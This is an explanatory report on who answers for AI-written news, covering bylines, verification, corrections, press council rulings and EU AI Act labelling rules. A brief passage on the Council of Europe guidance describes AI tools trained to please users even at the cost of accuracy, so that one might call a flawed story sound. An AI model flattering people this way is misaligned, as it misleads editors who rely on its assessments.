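# Who answers for news written or presented by AI: corrections, source checks, editorial responsibility and liability

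## What an AI byline is and what accountability for news requires

An AI byline names an AI system, or a newsroom desk that runs on AI, as the writer of a news story. A growing number of news organisations publish such stories. Others let AI draft stories that appear under a reporter's name, or use synthetic voices and faces to read the news. Accountability for news is older than AI bylines, and it means that a person or company is responsible for checking what a publication prints, correcting it and dealing with the people it harms. The question is who takes on these responsibilities when software does the writing.

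The question comes up in small crime stories such as Alaska News' *Troopers arrest Nikiski man, 41, accused of taking GPS-tracked items* (2026), which went online at 12:22 a.m. on 26 November. State troopers had left items containing GPS trackers on a road in Nikiski, and by the end of the day they had arrested a local man on theft charges. The story doesn't name him, but neighbours may recognise him in a place of a few thousand people. The author line reads "by Cale Green · draft by Walter AlaskaNews". Green is a person. According to Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026), Walter is an AI agent named after the newsreader Walter Cronkite, and the site has published thousands of its articles this year. The foot of the page also lists Green as the reviewer, near a link to the troopers' own dispatch and a button for suggesting a fix.

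Suppose the draft had reported a misdemeanour as a felony. The man could complain to Green or to Communities News, Inc., the company named in the site's copyright notice, but complaining to Walter would achieve nothing. He might also try to contact Lee and Lucas Brown, the twin brothers and software entrepreneurs behind Walter. *Twin tech founders who left Seattle for Alaska* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that they have set out to replace the traditional newsroom with AI.

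The author line would have helped him less two months earlier. Alaska News' *Troopers say Eagle River hunter used a $5 license* (2026), published on 27 September, reported an accusation that a duck hunter had falsely claimed a low income to get a cheap licence. Its only byline was "Bill AlaskaNews", another AI, with the tag "AI-drafted". By 21 October, when the site ran Alaska News' *Troopers cite Nikiski man over out-of-season moose* (2026), Green's name came first and Bill was credited only for the draft. But the page data that search engines read still lists Walter as the author of the November story.

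### Who appears as the author

The simplest arrangement is an AI byline on stories that a human edits. Cleveland.com, the website of Ohio's *Plain Dealer*, signs some stories "Cleveland.com Express Desk". According to its biography, quoted in Tobitt (2026), *AI in journalism*, a running list of failures for the trade magazine Press Gazette, the desk "uses AI tools to assist in producing content", and staff review and edit the result. *Business Insider* has its own AI News Desk, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*.

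The editor's role can vary a great deal. RuntimeWire, a start-up news site that Ingram described in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, promises "a human editor making the final call". By its own count, it published 1,627 articles in 11 weeks, 2.3% of the 71,796 that its software wrote. One careful editor might just be able to check the 21 or so articles published each day, but nobody could check about 930 drafts a day. Either software rejected most of the drafts or the editor rejected them without reading much, so "the final call" must mean something narrower than checking every draft.

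An AI-assisted story carries a person's byline, but AI does part of the research, drafting or editing. In the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism's AI anxieties*, Nick Lichtenberg of *Fortune* said the attraction is that machines "gather raw material quickly for you to check". At the *Plain Dealer*, AI also writes the draft. According to the Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (2026), a reporter sends notes and quotations to an editor, who prompts an AI tool to turn them into a draft. The editor reviews the draft and returns it to the reporter for a last check. The reporter's name then runs beside the words "Advance Local Express Desk", so the story carries both a personal byline and an AI byline.

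Publications disagree about how much of a signed piece must be the signer's own work. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* put a note on a Harvard professor's column because he had used AI to condense a longer draft, which the paper's code prohibits. Less than two weeks later the *Wall Street Journal* defended an article that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, saying it was his "genuine opinion". Both men could still answer for their arguments, but the papers differed over whether the wording also had to be their own.

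An AI persona is an invented journalist, with a name and usually a face and a biography, who gets the credit for AI-written stories. Some publishers label the persona as AI. *Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes Alberto Puliafito, writing in The Fix, on "Dr." Aria Bloom, a fictional reporter who no longer has a doctorate and now has the title AI Research Agent. Puliafito complains that nobody has settled who answers for her. The complaint is fair, because a reader who learns that Bloom is software still does not know whom to contact. Walter and Bill are somewhere between a desk label and a persona. The October moose story invited readers to subscribe "to support Bill AlaskaNews".

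Other publishers have passed AI personas off as human. Brown Brothers Media, which owns sites such as VegOut and Space Daily, published a huge number of AI-generated articles under invented contributors, according to Tobitt's account of an investigation by the website Futurism. The company's Justin Brown conceded that before May 2026 its bylines "did not identify real people" and that some biographies listed fake credentials. The names and biographies were therefore useless to a reader with a complaint about one of those articles.

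An AI presenter is a synthetic voice or figure that reads or hosts the news. Marketplace cites one at the US broadcaster Entravision. Presenting the news is separate from writing it, because a person may have written every word the presenter reads.

### What a byline is for

A byline gives credit, and reporters treat it as something they can withhold. In October 2026, unionised journalists at two Ohio papers, the *Akron Beacon Journal* and the *Record-Courier*, demanded that their employer remove their names from stories that carry an AI chatbot, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). They seem to believe that by signing a story they vouch for what appears around it as well as for the text.

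A byline also shows who gathered the facts. Jamie Heller, the editor-in-chief of *Business Insider*, told TheWrap that this work includes getting people on the phone and bearing witness at events, and that "AI does zero of that". In the Nikiski case, the troopers gathered the facts. The story attributes its account of the arrest to their dispatch, adds the thresholds in state theft law, and includes no comment from the accused man. A byline with only a reporter's name would have suggested firsthand reporting that the story does not contain.

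A byline also lets readers know whom to approach with a complaint. Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter in Cleveland, was on her honeymoon when Cleveland.com published a story under her name that she had neither written nor reviewed. "Does cleveland.com think they just own my name now?" she asked on X. Anyone with a complaint would have been directed to a person who had no idea what the story was based on. The site has since moved the story to its Express Desk, with a note that it had added a reporter's byline in error.

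News can do without personal bylines. *The Economist* has left most of its articles unsigned for generations, and its readers know which company to write to. An AI byline therefore need not leave a gap in accountability, but there is one when readers cannot find the publisher or when the person named as reviewer did not review the article.

### The five duties

Editorial responsibility is the duty of a named person or company to answer for what is published, whoever or whatever produced it. In practice, it consists of five duties.

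A publisher has to verify a story before publication. This requires human review, in which a competent person checks the substance rather than only checking the spelling or clicking an approval button. For the Nikiski story, a reviewer would open the dispatch, check the man's age, the charges and the value of the goods against it, and look up the statute. The publisher also has to disclose to the audience, in a label, note or spoken notice, that AI wrote, altered or presented the item.

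When a story is wrong, the publisher has to correct it. A correction is a published notice of what was wrong and what is right. A silent edit changes the story without telling readers, and a retraction withdraws the whole story, with or without an explanation. *Recursive press freedom as the capacity to control and learn from mistakes* treats the press's power to define and fix its own errors as a key aspect of press freedom, which gives publishers their own reason to take corrections seriously.

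The publisher has to answer complaints, either directly or before a press council, which is a usually voluntary body that keeps a code of journalistic conduct and decides complaints under it. The publisher also has to bear legal liability, for example for defamation, which means publishing to others a false statement of fact that damages a person's or company's reputation.

*Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), drew on research into 97 policies and found that they commonly emphasize disclosure, human supervision and verification. Few of the policies give concrete steps for carrying out these priorities, and some call for "appropriate" uses without defining the word. Claudia Báez, a member of the group behind the review, has seen Latin American newsrooms where human checks still exist as a concept but do little as a safeguard.

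Software can do parts of the work, such as comparing a draft with a dispatch, labelling every story from a given desk, and drafting a correction. It cannot answer to a press council, because councils hear complaints against publications and journalists, and an AI system has no standing there. It also cannot be held liable, because a court needs a defendant that the law recognises as a person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company. A claimant who wins damages also needs a defendant with assets, and Walter has none.

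Part of verification also requires a person. When a source denies having said something, the reporter who was in the room can testify to it, produce a notebook and be cross-examined. A recording may be better evidence than any memory, but the software that transcribed it cannot testify under oath. Software that received only someone's notes cannot provide any evidence beyond them.

Reputation matters too. A reporter who invents a quotation may never work in news again, and editors rely on that risk more than they usually admit. An AI name has no career to lose. When Brown Brothers Media replaced its invented contributors with bylines such as "Space Daily Editorial Team", no contributor suffered for it. *Did I Really Say That?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026), by someone whom a European journalist had misquoted with the help of AI, argues that blaming a chatbot provides little accountability.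 That seems right, and it applies to companies as much as to individual writers, because the publisher chose to use the tool and can be made to answer for that choice.

### How a language model invents things

Verification weighs more heavily on AI-written news because of the way the software produces text. A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of all those steps:

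P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". No term in the formula represents whether the passage is true. The model's accuracy comes indirectly from training text that is mostly accurate on well-covered subjects, from developers later rewarding correct answers, and from any source document a publisher supplies. That is enough for the model to name the capital of France. But if it is reporting what a mayor said last Tuesday, the likely words may differ from the real ones, and the model can write them just as fluently.

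AI tools are prone to misquoting people because they generate quotation marks like any other token, and nothing forces the words between them to match a source. On 1 May 2026 the *New York Times* corrected a remark it had attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader. The remark was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had put in quotation marks. The editors' note placed the duty to check on the reporter, who "should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned." Newer models, and models that work from a supplied document, make things up less often, but an editor who has seen fifty clean drafts in a row is likely to read the next one less closely.

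Automation in journalism is far older than these models; CNTI dates it back more than 50 years. In 2014 the Associated Press began to automate its reports on company earnings, and other publishers did the same with sports results. That year the *Los Angeles Times* published a story about a California earthquake online within three minutes, using a program called Quakebot that turned government alerts into draft articles.

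Those systems filled in templates, which a person had written in advance with gaps for details such as the company's name, the profit or the final score. The software could add only what the template provided for, so errors in a story usually came from the data. In June 2017 Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had actually happened in 1925. The US Geological Survey had been revising its record of the earthquake and sent out an alert by mistake. Anyone could compare the story with the alert and find the bad entry.

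Templates and language models differ most clearly when data is missing. A template with an empty field stops or prints something visibly broken. Tobitt records a case from May 2026 in which a journalist at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier article. The tool produced results even though the article was never entered into it. *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist. An editor can check a template story against its data feed, but has to trace each name, figure and quotation in a model's draft to a source outside the draft, because an invented sentence can read just as well as an accurate one.

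## What press councils require and how they have ruled

A press council lets people complain about a news story without going to court. When someone complains about a member publication, a committee compares the story with the council's code, hears the publisher's side and issues a decision. A publisher that loses a serious case has to print the decision, and the embarrassment is the usual penalty. Complainants do not normally receive any money.

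### How a complaint proceeds

The Dutch council sets four conditions on its complaint form (Raad voor de Journalistiek, *Klachtformulier*, 2026). Complainants must have a personal stake in the matter, first approach the person in charge of the publication, complain within six months of the conduct, and choose the council instead of the courts. The Swiss council likewise drops a complaint if the complainant also sues. Someone wrongly called a thief in an AI-written story therefore has to decide early whether to seek a published finding or damages.

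Requiring a personal stake may leave nobody able to complain about invented news. If AI makes up a family, no family member exists to complain, and a Dutch reader who notices the invention would probably not qualify. In Britain, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates most national newspapers, hears accuracy complaints from readers with no connection to the story. Both British cases described below began with such complaints.

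Most complaints fail. The Swiss council received 178 in 2025, according to Schweizer Presserat's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). Of the 80 it closed, it upheld 20 wholly or partly, rejected 25 and declined to examine 35, mostly because they were plainly unfounded. When the German council upholds a complaint, it issues a notice for a minor breach, a disapproval for a worse one and a reprimand for a serious one. It normally expects the publication to print a reprimand.

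Press councils' rules and rulings do not bind publishers that have not joined. On 1 June 2026 the Österreichischer Presserat (2026), Austria's press council, wrote a letter about a krone.at article on a proposed ban on names such as "tofu sausage". The owner of the *Kronen Zeitung*, the tabloid behind the site, has not accepted the council's jurisdiction, so the council can criticise the article but cannot oblige the paper to print the criticism. The Nikiski man in the Alaska News story would have no national press council to complain to, because the United States has not had one since the 1980s. Even if it had one, a company that invents its contributors seems unlikely to join voluntarily.

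AI is also affecting how councils handle complaints. IPSO has received complaints, apparently written with AI, that cite clauses missing from its code or credit it with powers it doesn't have. Press Gazette's *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over 'AI-generated' Misan Harriman complaints* reports that 25,000 complaints arrived about articles on the head of London's Southbank Centre, nearly four times IPSO's latest annual total of 6,534. A council as small as Switzerland's could hardly read that many. Since 1 January 2026, the Schweizer Presserat's rules of procedure, *Geschäftsreglement* (2025), have allowed it to send back vexatious or plainly irrelevant submissions without further process. The Australian Press Council (2026) is testing whether AI can help it handle complaints, using licensed tools and entering no personal data about complainants.

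### What the councils ask of publishers

Some councils have written AI into their codes, some have issued advice, and some have done neither. Germany's council changed its code on 18 September 2024. Publishers that sign up to the code now accept responsibility for all editorial content, however they produced it, explicitly including artificially generated content (Deutscher Presserat, *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich*, 2024). The Swiss Press Council's *Guidelines*, adopted on 17 January 2024, apply the existing declaration of journalists' duties to AI point by point.

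The Press Council of South Africa's *Guidance note on Artificial Intelligence* is not binding, and nobody can lodge a complaint under it. A reader who wants to complain about an unlabelled AI story has to show a breach of the ordinary Press Code, for example on accuracy.

Britain's second, smaller press regulator, Impress, revised its Standards Code in 2022–23. The revised code requires human oversight and clear labelling of AI-generated content, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal database of the European Audiovisual Observatory. Impress' best practice note *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) adds definitions and stresses human review. IPSO's Editors' Code has no AI clause. Elizabeth Steigenberger, IPSO's standards policy officer, wrote in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* in early 2026 that the code covers all published content, "whatever tools are used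 in its creation". The code went out to public consultation in 2026, and the law firm Wiggin identified AI as one area that might get more attention.

The Dutch council also relies on its existing code, as its chairman explains in the European Federation of Journalists' *Media councils are developing guidelines on AI and ethics*. The table compares these six councils on five questions.

| Council | Who is responsible? | Is human review required? | When must a publisher disclose AI? | What about sources? | What about corrections? |
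|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press Council of South Africa (advice only) | The member publication | Yes, by "human eyes and hands" | On items made with AI tools, plus a public policy statement | Journalists should check facts in AI text carefully | Nothing specific, apart from correcting bias |
| Swiss Press Council (January 2024) | Journalists and editors | Yes, for truth, accuracy and reliability | Content made with AI should carry a mark | Journalists must know, evaluate and name them | Nothing specific to AI |
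| Deutscher Presserat (September 2024) | The newsroom | No separate rule; the general duty of care applies | Images only, as symbolic illustrations | General duty of care | General duty to correct |
| IPSO, in Steigenberger's account (2026) | The publisher | No separate rule, but "effective oversight" | No separate rule; attribution must not mislead | "Robust source-checking" | Promptly and with due prominence |
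| Impress, in IRIS Merlin's account (2022–23 code) | The publisher | Yes, to ensure accuracy | Clear label on AI-generated content | Advice on verifying sources | General accuracy clause |
| Dutch council, as the European Federation of Journalists quote it | Whoever bears editorial responsibility | Ordinary code | Ordinary code | Ordinary code | Ordinary code |

All six councils hold the publisher or its journalists responsible, and none lets a newsroom shift the blame to a software company. The German council was similarly strict about conventional bought-in material in March 2026. The magazine *TV Digital* had run health pages that promoted individual products, and its editors said the pages came from Onmeda, another title from the same publishing house. The council still held the magazine responsible, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung*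 (2026). It would probably rule the same way if an editor blamed an AI supplier.

The councils are much vaguer about human review. "Human eyes and hands" could mean an hour with the source documents or thirty seconds with a draft. The Swiss guidelines go furthest by naming the criteria, but they don't specify how long a review should take, which documents the reviewer should open or whether anyone should keep a record.

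*Standards for AI in Journalism* (2025), by Media Matters for Democracy, a Pakistani non-profit that is not a press council, sets out more exact rules. It asks newsrooms to record a responsible editor for every item, even if readers never see the name. It also asks them to log the AI tool and its version, what they used it for, the data or prompts they entered, the reviewer's name and the steps taken to verify the result. Keeping these records might burden a small newsroom, but an editor could consult them instead of relying on memory if someone disputed a quotation six months later.

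The councils disagree most about disclosure. The Swiss and South African councils and Impress all favour telling readers about AI-written text, while Germany's council sees no need to. The labelling duty in the EU's AI Act is a separate legal requirement. The Flemish council in Belgium also favours disclosure, and was the first in Europe to add an AI guideline to its code. Its former secretary general, Pieter Knapen, told the European Federation of Journalists that the guideline has two essential parts: the editorial office is always responsible, and the public should know about the use of AI.

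The Swiss rule requires journalists to know, evaluate and name the sources behind AI-generated content to the same extent as for any other story. This is stricter than it looks, because an answer generated from a language model's training data comes without a list of sources. The journalist has to find independent support for each claim, which makes the answer little more than a tip. Cyprus takes a similar position. Its media ethics committee added an AI provision to its code on 27 August 2025 (Themistokleous, *New addition to the Code of Ethics for Journalists in Cyprus*, 2025). The provision requires journalists to keep human oversight at every stage and bars them from using AI as a primary source of information or opinion (Cyprus Mail, *AI cannot replace human journalists, rules confirm*, 2025).

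Corrections get the least attention. The South African and Swiss councils leave them to their general codes, and IPSO wants publishers to act swiftly whether or not an error is "AI-related". This makes sense for people harmed by a story, who mainly need the record corrected. But it lets a publisher print an adequate correction without telling readers that AI caused the mistake, and readers who don't know the cause can't judge whether to expect more such errors.

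### The Council of Europe's guidance

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, deals with newsrooms only indirectly. Its media committee adopted the *Guidelines on the responsible implementation of artificial intelligence systems in journalism* in 2023. The guidelines start from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, and from journalism's role in letting the public form opinions.

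The Council of Europe's newer *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) went to government representatives in a version dated 10 March for their meeting on 8 April. It covers AI in general, and its recommendations are mainly for governments and technology companies. The expert committee that worked on it divides the making of an AI product into three layers. Developers train a base model on a large body of data, turn it into a tool that follows instructions, and then adapt that tool into a product such as a chatbot.

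Each layer can introduce faults that end up in a news story. In the first, English dominates the training data, which puts newsrooms working in smaller languages at a disadvantage. In the second, developers may train a tool to please its user even when that makes it less accurate (sycophancy). If an editor asks such a tool whether a story is sound, the tool may well answer yes. In the third, a developer can reduce the risk of faults by connecting the product to trusted sources that it looks up before answering.

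Press councils have no authority over model developers, because developers are not their members. A council can only ask whether the publisher should have noticed the fault. The two kinds of guidance therefore complement each other, although readers can complain only under the councils' codes. Reporters Without Borders initiated the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism in 2023. Ricardo Gutiérrez, the general secretary of the European Federation of Journalists, thought it "a pity" that the charter did not mention press councils' role in judging how the media use AI.

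### Does AI need its own rules?

Frits van Exter, the chairman of the Dutch council, argues against special rules for AI. His council issues such statements only when its code gives too little guidance on something new, and he doesn't think AI qualifies. He says somebody is responsible for every publication, whether the author was "the editor-in-chief, an intern or a chatbot". Manfred Protze, the German council's spokesman, likewise says that who made an article, and with what tools, plays no part in judging a complaint about it.

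This position is easier to apply, and its defenders could make more of that. A council that asks only whether the story is true and whether anybody checked it doesn't have to find out whether AI was involved. A council that forbids something only when AI does it must find that out first, but it has no power to search a newsroom's computers, and AI-detection software makes mistakes.

In June 2026 the German Press Council reprimanded two publications for false reporting. *Das Neue Blatt* had announced a "lightning divorce" between Prince Harry and Meghan, giving details without naming sources, and the council saw no sign of any research. The *Berliner Zeitung* website had reported on 31 December 2025 that Ukraine was rejecting a Christmas ceasefire, though Russia had not offered one that year. The council saw clear signs that the article reused a 2023 story, including a quotation from a Russian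 army spokesman with its date removed. Both articles resemble what a careless newsroom might get from a chatbot, but the council's published account, Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Falschberichterstattung und Schleichwerbung* (2026), does not mention AI in either case. The existing rules on truthfulness and care were enough for the council to issue the reprimands.

The argument for special rules is strongest where nothing in a story is false. In the same month, the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* stopped publishing columns by Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, its former editor-in-chief, because he had written opinion pieces with AI and told nobody. He apologised, and the paper took several columns offline. Even if every fact in them was right and Casdorff held every opinion, so that he broke no rule about accuracy, readers who thought they were getting his judgement and prose might still feel cheated.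 Vera Katzenberger, a media researcher at Leipzig University, told DW in *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) that the public could well see this as deception. She wants newsrooms to settle which forms of AI help they allow, when they must label the result and how much of the work must be the author's own.

Not everyone agrees that readers are owed this. Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer, criticised the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* for deleting a politician's AI-written guest article. He then had an AI write a polemic against the paper and published it under his own byline.

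Another reason to write AI rules down is that reporters can then check in advance whether they may, for example, paste in a chatbot's summary. Under a general code, a publisher finds out only afterwards whether it went wrong. The Dutch journalists' union has written AI rules, although the country's press council sees no need for them. Its model guideline, NVJ's *Modelrichtlijn AI in de Journalistiek*, sets a minimum for newsrooms, but a publisher's own policy takes precedence. In Germany, the union magazine Menschen Machen Medien's *Grenzen der KI im Journalismus* (2026) complained in October that more and more publishers use AI without binding rules. In addition to their press council's guidelines, Swiss publishers, broadcasters and the national news agency have adopted their own code of conduct, according to Digital Watch's *Swiss media groups launch responsible AI journalism framework*.

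Van Exter seems right about responsibility and accuracy, where an AI clause mostly repeats what the code already requires. His case is weaker on disclosure. People writing codes before 2022 could assume that a person had written any text with a person's byline, so they had no reason to specify when this was required. A council can extend a general principle such as truthfulness to cover disclosure, as Germany's has done once, but publishers could not have known in advance what it would allow.

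### Rulings on AI text and images

Few press council rulings are about AI. The German council dealt with 285 complaints and issued 37 reprimands at its March and June 2026 sittings, and it described only one of the reprimands as an AI case. That case can usefully be compared with a reprimand from December 2023.

The case concerned a cookery supplement to the magazine *Lisa* with 99 pasta recipes. Software had generated the recipes and the photographs of the finished dishes, and the magazine labelled neither. The German Press Council ruled that the pictures misled readers, because its code requires publications to mark symbolic illustrations as such. It found nothing wrong with the recipes, since the code contains no duty to label text, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Mit KI generierte Bilder müssen gekennzeichnet werden* (2023). But a recipe implies much the same thing as a photograph,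 that somebody cooked the dish, so exempting recipes is harder to defend than requiring labels on photographs.

The 2026 case concerned a text on Business-Insider.de, a first-person account published under a woman's name that said working from home with a toddler had fulfilled her but also made her lonely. The council found that the author was an AI, so nobody had had the experience described. It reprimanded the site for serious breaches of the duties to take care and to correct errors, and for a breach of truthfulness that, in its view, did great damage to the credibility of the media. It did not mention a missing label.

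The release does not name the supposed author. *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that the two publications took down essays by "Margaux Blanchard" in 2025 over suspicions that AI had written them. The timing makes a connection with this case plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

The council found that Business-Insider.de had failed to correct its article, even though the site had deleted it by the time of the ruling. The council doesn't spell out why, but its other decisions suggest a reason. In December 2025 it reprimanded an outlet that had copied a story from *Bild*'s website that contained invented details. When the errors became public, that outlet also deleted the story without openly correcting it, which the council found to be a flagrant breach, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Mehrere Rügen für Nahost-Berichterstattung*.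 In another case it faulted a news site for replacing a wrong report with a better one without telling readers that the first had been wrong. In Germany, then, editing or deleting an article without telling readers about the error doesn't count as a correction, and publishers that quietly delete faulty AI articles are taking a risk.

In Britain, IPSO came close to ruling on a case of suspected AI-generated text. On 16 August 2024 the *Hull Daily Mail* published an online guide to property laws that homeowners might be breaking, including a "Street Naming and Numbering Regulation 1999" that supposedly carried a fine of up to £500 for failing to display a house number. No such regulation exists. A reader, Ben Munro, complained to IPSO that he believed AI had generated the passage, and he also pointed out two mistakes about real laws. HoldtheFrontPage's *Regional daily website posted guide to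 non-existent property law* reports that the paper amended the article and added a footnote, then offered to remove the article and publish a separate correction once IPSO began to investigate. Munro asked for the copies on its sister titles' websites to be removed too, and all of them came down on 20 December.

IPSO made no finding on whether the paper had breached the code or whether AI was involved, because the two sides had settled. The *Mail* said only that it had found the information online and published it in good faith. The error could have come from a chatbot's answer, a web page written by a chatbot, or an ordinary human mistake. Good faith was irrelevant in any case, since anyone can search Britain's legislation online for free and would have found nothing under that name.

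The Hull case suggests why there are so few rulings. Readers can see that a law cited in a story does not exist, but they can only guess how it got there. Publishers have good reason to settle a complaint before a committee asks how the error happened. In countries where using AI is not itself a breach, a council that finds a story false has little need to establish whether AI was involved.

### Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk

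The most important ruling so far for AI-written news concerns an article written by a person. The *Telegraph* published it on its website on 25 May 2025. It described a couple who earned £345,000 but could no longer afford five holidays because private school fees had risen. According to the article, the bill for their three children had gone from £55,000 to £70,000 "almost overnight", and the couple had let their gardener go when he raised his price from £230 a year to £245. The article gave the father's age as 38 and said the family came from Singapore but had lived in New York for 20 years. It included captioned photographs of the family.

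Several people complained to IPSO, which made one of them, the freelance journalist Ian Fraser, the lead complainant. He did not believe the family existed. He had traced the photographs to picture agencies, which dated them to 2012 and 2014. He could find no record of the couple online, the dates of their moves made no sense to him, and he doubted that people with that income would balk at an extra £15.

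Many readers suspected that AI was involved. The *Telegraph* denied it, and Charlotte Tobitt's report, *Telegraph declines to tell regulator how fake banker story got published*, supports the denial. A real journalist had interviewed a man by phone, in a call arranged by a public relations agent for Saltus, a financial planning firm whose research on school fees appeared in the article. The man gave a false name, and the journalist seems to have believed him.

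The newspaper removed the article seven hours after publication, before it knew of any complaint to IPSO. It published an apology on 18 June, 24 days after the article appeared, admitting that the pictures were stock images and that it had "not been able to verify the details published". It linked to the apology from its homepage for 24 hours and also ran it in the corrections column and on social media.

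The *Telegraph* conceded that it had not taken due care and that nobody had made the necessary checks before publication, but it argued that it had put the matter right promptly and prominently. It said the apology had taken time because it had interviewed nine people and had to consider possible legal and personnel issues, and that it had since reminded staff how to handle case studies. Fraser replied that the apology was late, appeared only online and failed to explain how the article had come about. When IPSO asked for that explanation, the paper declined to give it, citing confidential internal investigations, and added that it had already apologised.

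In *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026), IPSO's committee ruled against the *Telegraph* on two parts of Clause 1, the accuracy clause. The first part requires publishers to take care not to publish inaccurate information. The committee expected the paper to show what steps it had taken, but the paper produced no evidence of adequate checks. The paper had also established within hours of publication that it could not stand by the story, which made it hard to argue that the problem could not have been found sooner. The committee called this a "serious failure".

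IPSO found the whole article significantly inaccurate without requiring Fraser to prove that the family was fictitious. It identified two definite errors, the photographs and the gardener's price, which the paper blamed on a subeditor. For the rest, it relied on the paper's own loss of confidence in the article and the lack of any evidence that the family existed.

The second part of the clause requires a prompt and prominent correction, with an apology where appropriate. IPSO welcomed the apology, but the *Telegraph* could not write an adequate correction because it didn't know which of the remaining details were true. The committee attributed this to the original failure to check. It decided that no correction could repair the article and ordered the paper to publish IPSO's ruling as a separate article. It also required links to the ruling from the apology and, for 24 hours, from the top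 half of the homepage. The decision came out on 2 March 2026, just over nine months after Fraser complained, and included no fine.

The same reasoning would apply to a publisher that printed an AI draft. Once a complaint raised real doubts, the publisher would have to show what somebody had checked, and a log entry recording that an editor clicked "approve" would probably be weak evidence. The publisher would need something from outside the draft, such as the dispatch, the recording or notes of a call to the source. Without it, the publisher would also struggle to write a proper correction, because an editor who never traced the draft's claims cannot tell which ones to withdraw.

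The ruling also shows the limits of IPSO's power. The *Telegraph* refused to explain how the story got into print, yet IPSO gave it the same order to publish that it might have given had the paper cooperated. Public information about the phone call comes from a trade magazine.

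## When the law requires AI-written news to be labelled

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required publishers to label some AI-written news, and public authorities can fine those that fail to. A press council, by contrast, can embarrass a publisher but can't fine it, and has no power over companies that never joined.

The article covers text that a deployer generates or manipulates with AI and publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The deployer must tell readers that AI generated or manipulated the text, with two exceptions. The first is for uses that the law authorises for fighting crime, such as an automated police warning about a terrorist threat. The second, which matters far more to newsrooms, is for text that has gone through human review or editorial control, provided a person or company holds editorial responsibility for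 publishing it.

Most of these terms are ambiguous, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain them one by one. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In a covering note, the European Commission (2026) said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The duty to label did not depend on their adoption.

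### Who has to label, and which texts

A deployer is whoever decides to use an AI system and chooses its purpose, even if another company built and runs the software. For news, that is normally the publisher. Journalists who follow the publisher's instructions are not separate deployers, and the publisher remains responsible when a freelancer operates the tool on its behalf. A platform or broadcaster that only passes on someone else's AI text is not a deployer.

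The labelling requirement covers publishers outside the EU if they foresee readers inside it. The Commission counts posting a deep fake on the open internet as foreseeing an EU audience, which suggests that this test is easy to meet. Alaska News could still argue that it doesn't expect people in the EU to read its reports on thefts in Nikiski.

Text counts as published when a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. A subscription site therefore qualifies, while a company intranet or a small private chat group doesn't. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one person at their request isn't published either. This is a large gap, because a million people could each receive a slightly different summary of the same event and this rule would cover none of them. A separate part of Article 50 requires that people know they are dealing with an AI,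 unless that is obvious.

A text must convey knowledge, opinions or facts to count as informing the public, so the labelling rule covers AI-written commentary as well as reporting. The Commission also reads "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, courts and policing, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. Local matters count too. The Commission gives the example of a lifestyle site comparing how different diets affect a disease. The troopers' arrest in Nikiski would easily qualify. The 99 pasta recipes in *Lisa* probably would not, unless they came with health claims.

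The labelling requirement applies only to news published from 2 August onwards. Publishers don't have to label their archives, but they do have to label an article AI wrote in July if they publish it on or after that date.

### What earns the exemption

To qualify for the exemption, a publisher must meet two conditions. The first is human review or editorial control. In the Commission's definition, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can in practice approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.

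Fact-checking is the minimum for review, and the Commission also mentions it, along with the trustworthiness of sources, in its account of editorial control. The exemption would make little sense without it, because a reviewer who looks only at the prose will miss the errors that most need catching. The Commission expressly says that spell-checking, automated review and quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the text are not sufficient review. An editorial policy on file isn't enough either. In one of the Commission's examples of failure, a second AI system reviews and edits an article before a human checks the grammar.

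The second condition is that a person or company bears ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Readers must be able to find out who that is and how to contact them, but the publisher may put this information in its website's terms and conditions, where readers may have to search for it. The Commission is stricter about labels. A label does not count if it appears only in terms of use that people seldom read, so readers will see straight away when AI wrote an unchecked article.

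The Commission is more lenient with established media, which may rely on their existing editorial processes and standards. The better reading is that a newspaper needs no new procedure for AI but still has to apply its existing one to the particular text. Otherwise, a written policy alone would be enough to earn the exemption.

### One summary, four versions

The Commission's first example of a text that may need a label is a newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. The summary may need a label even though a person wrote the article. The AI could misreport the decision, for example by writing that the council had voted to close the swimming pool when it had voted to consult residents about closing it.

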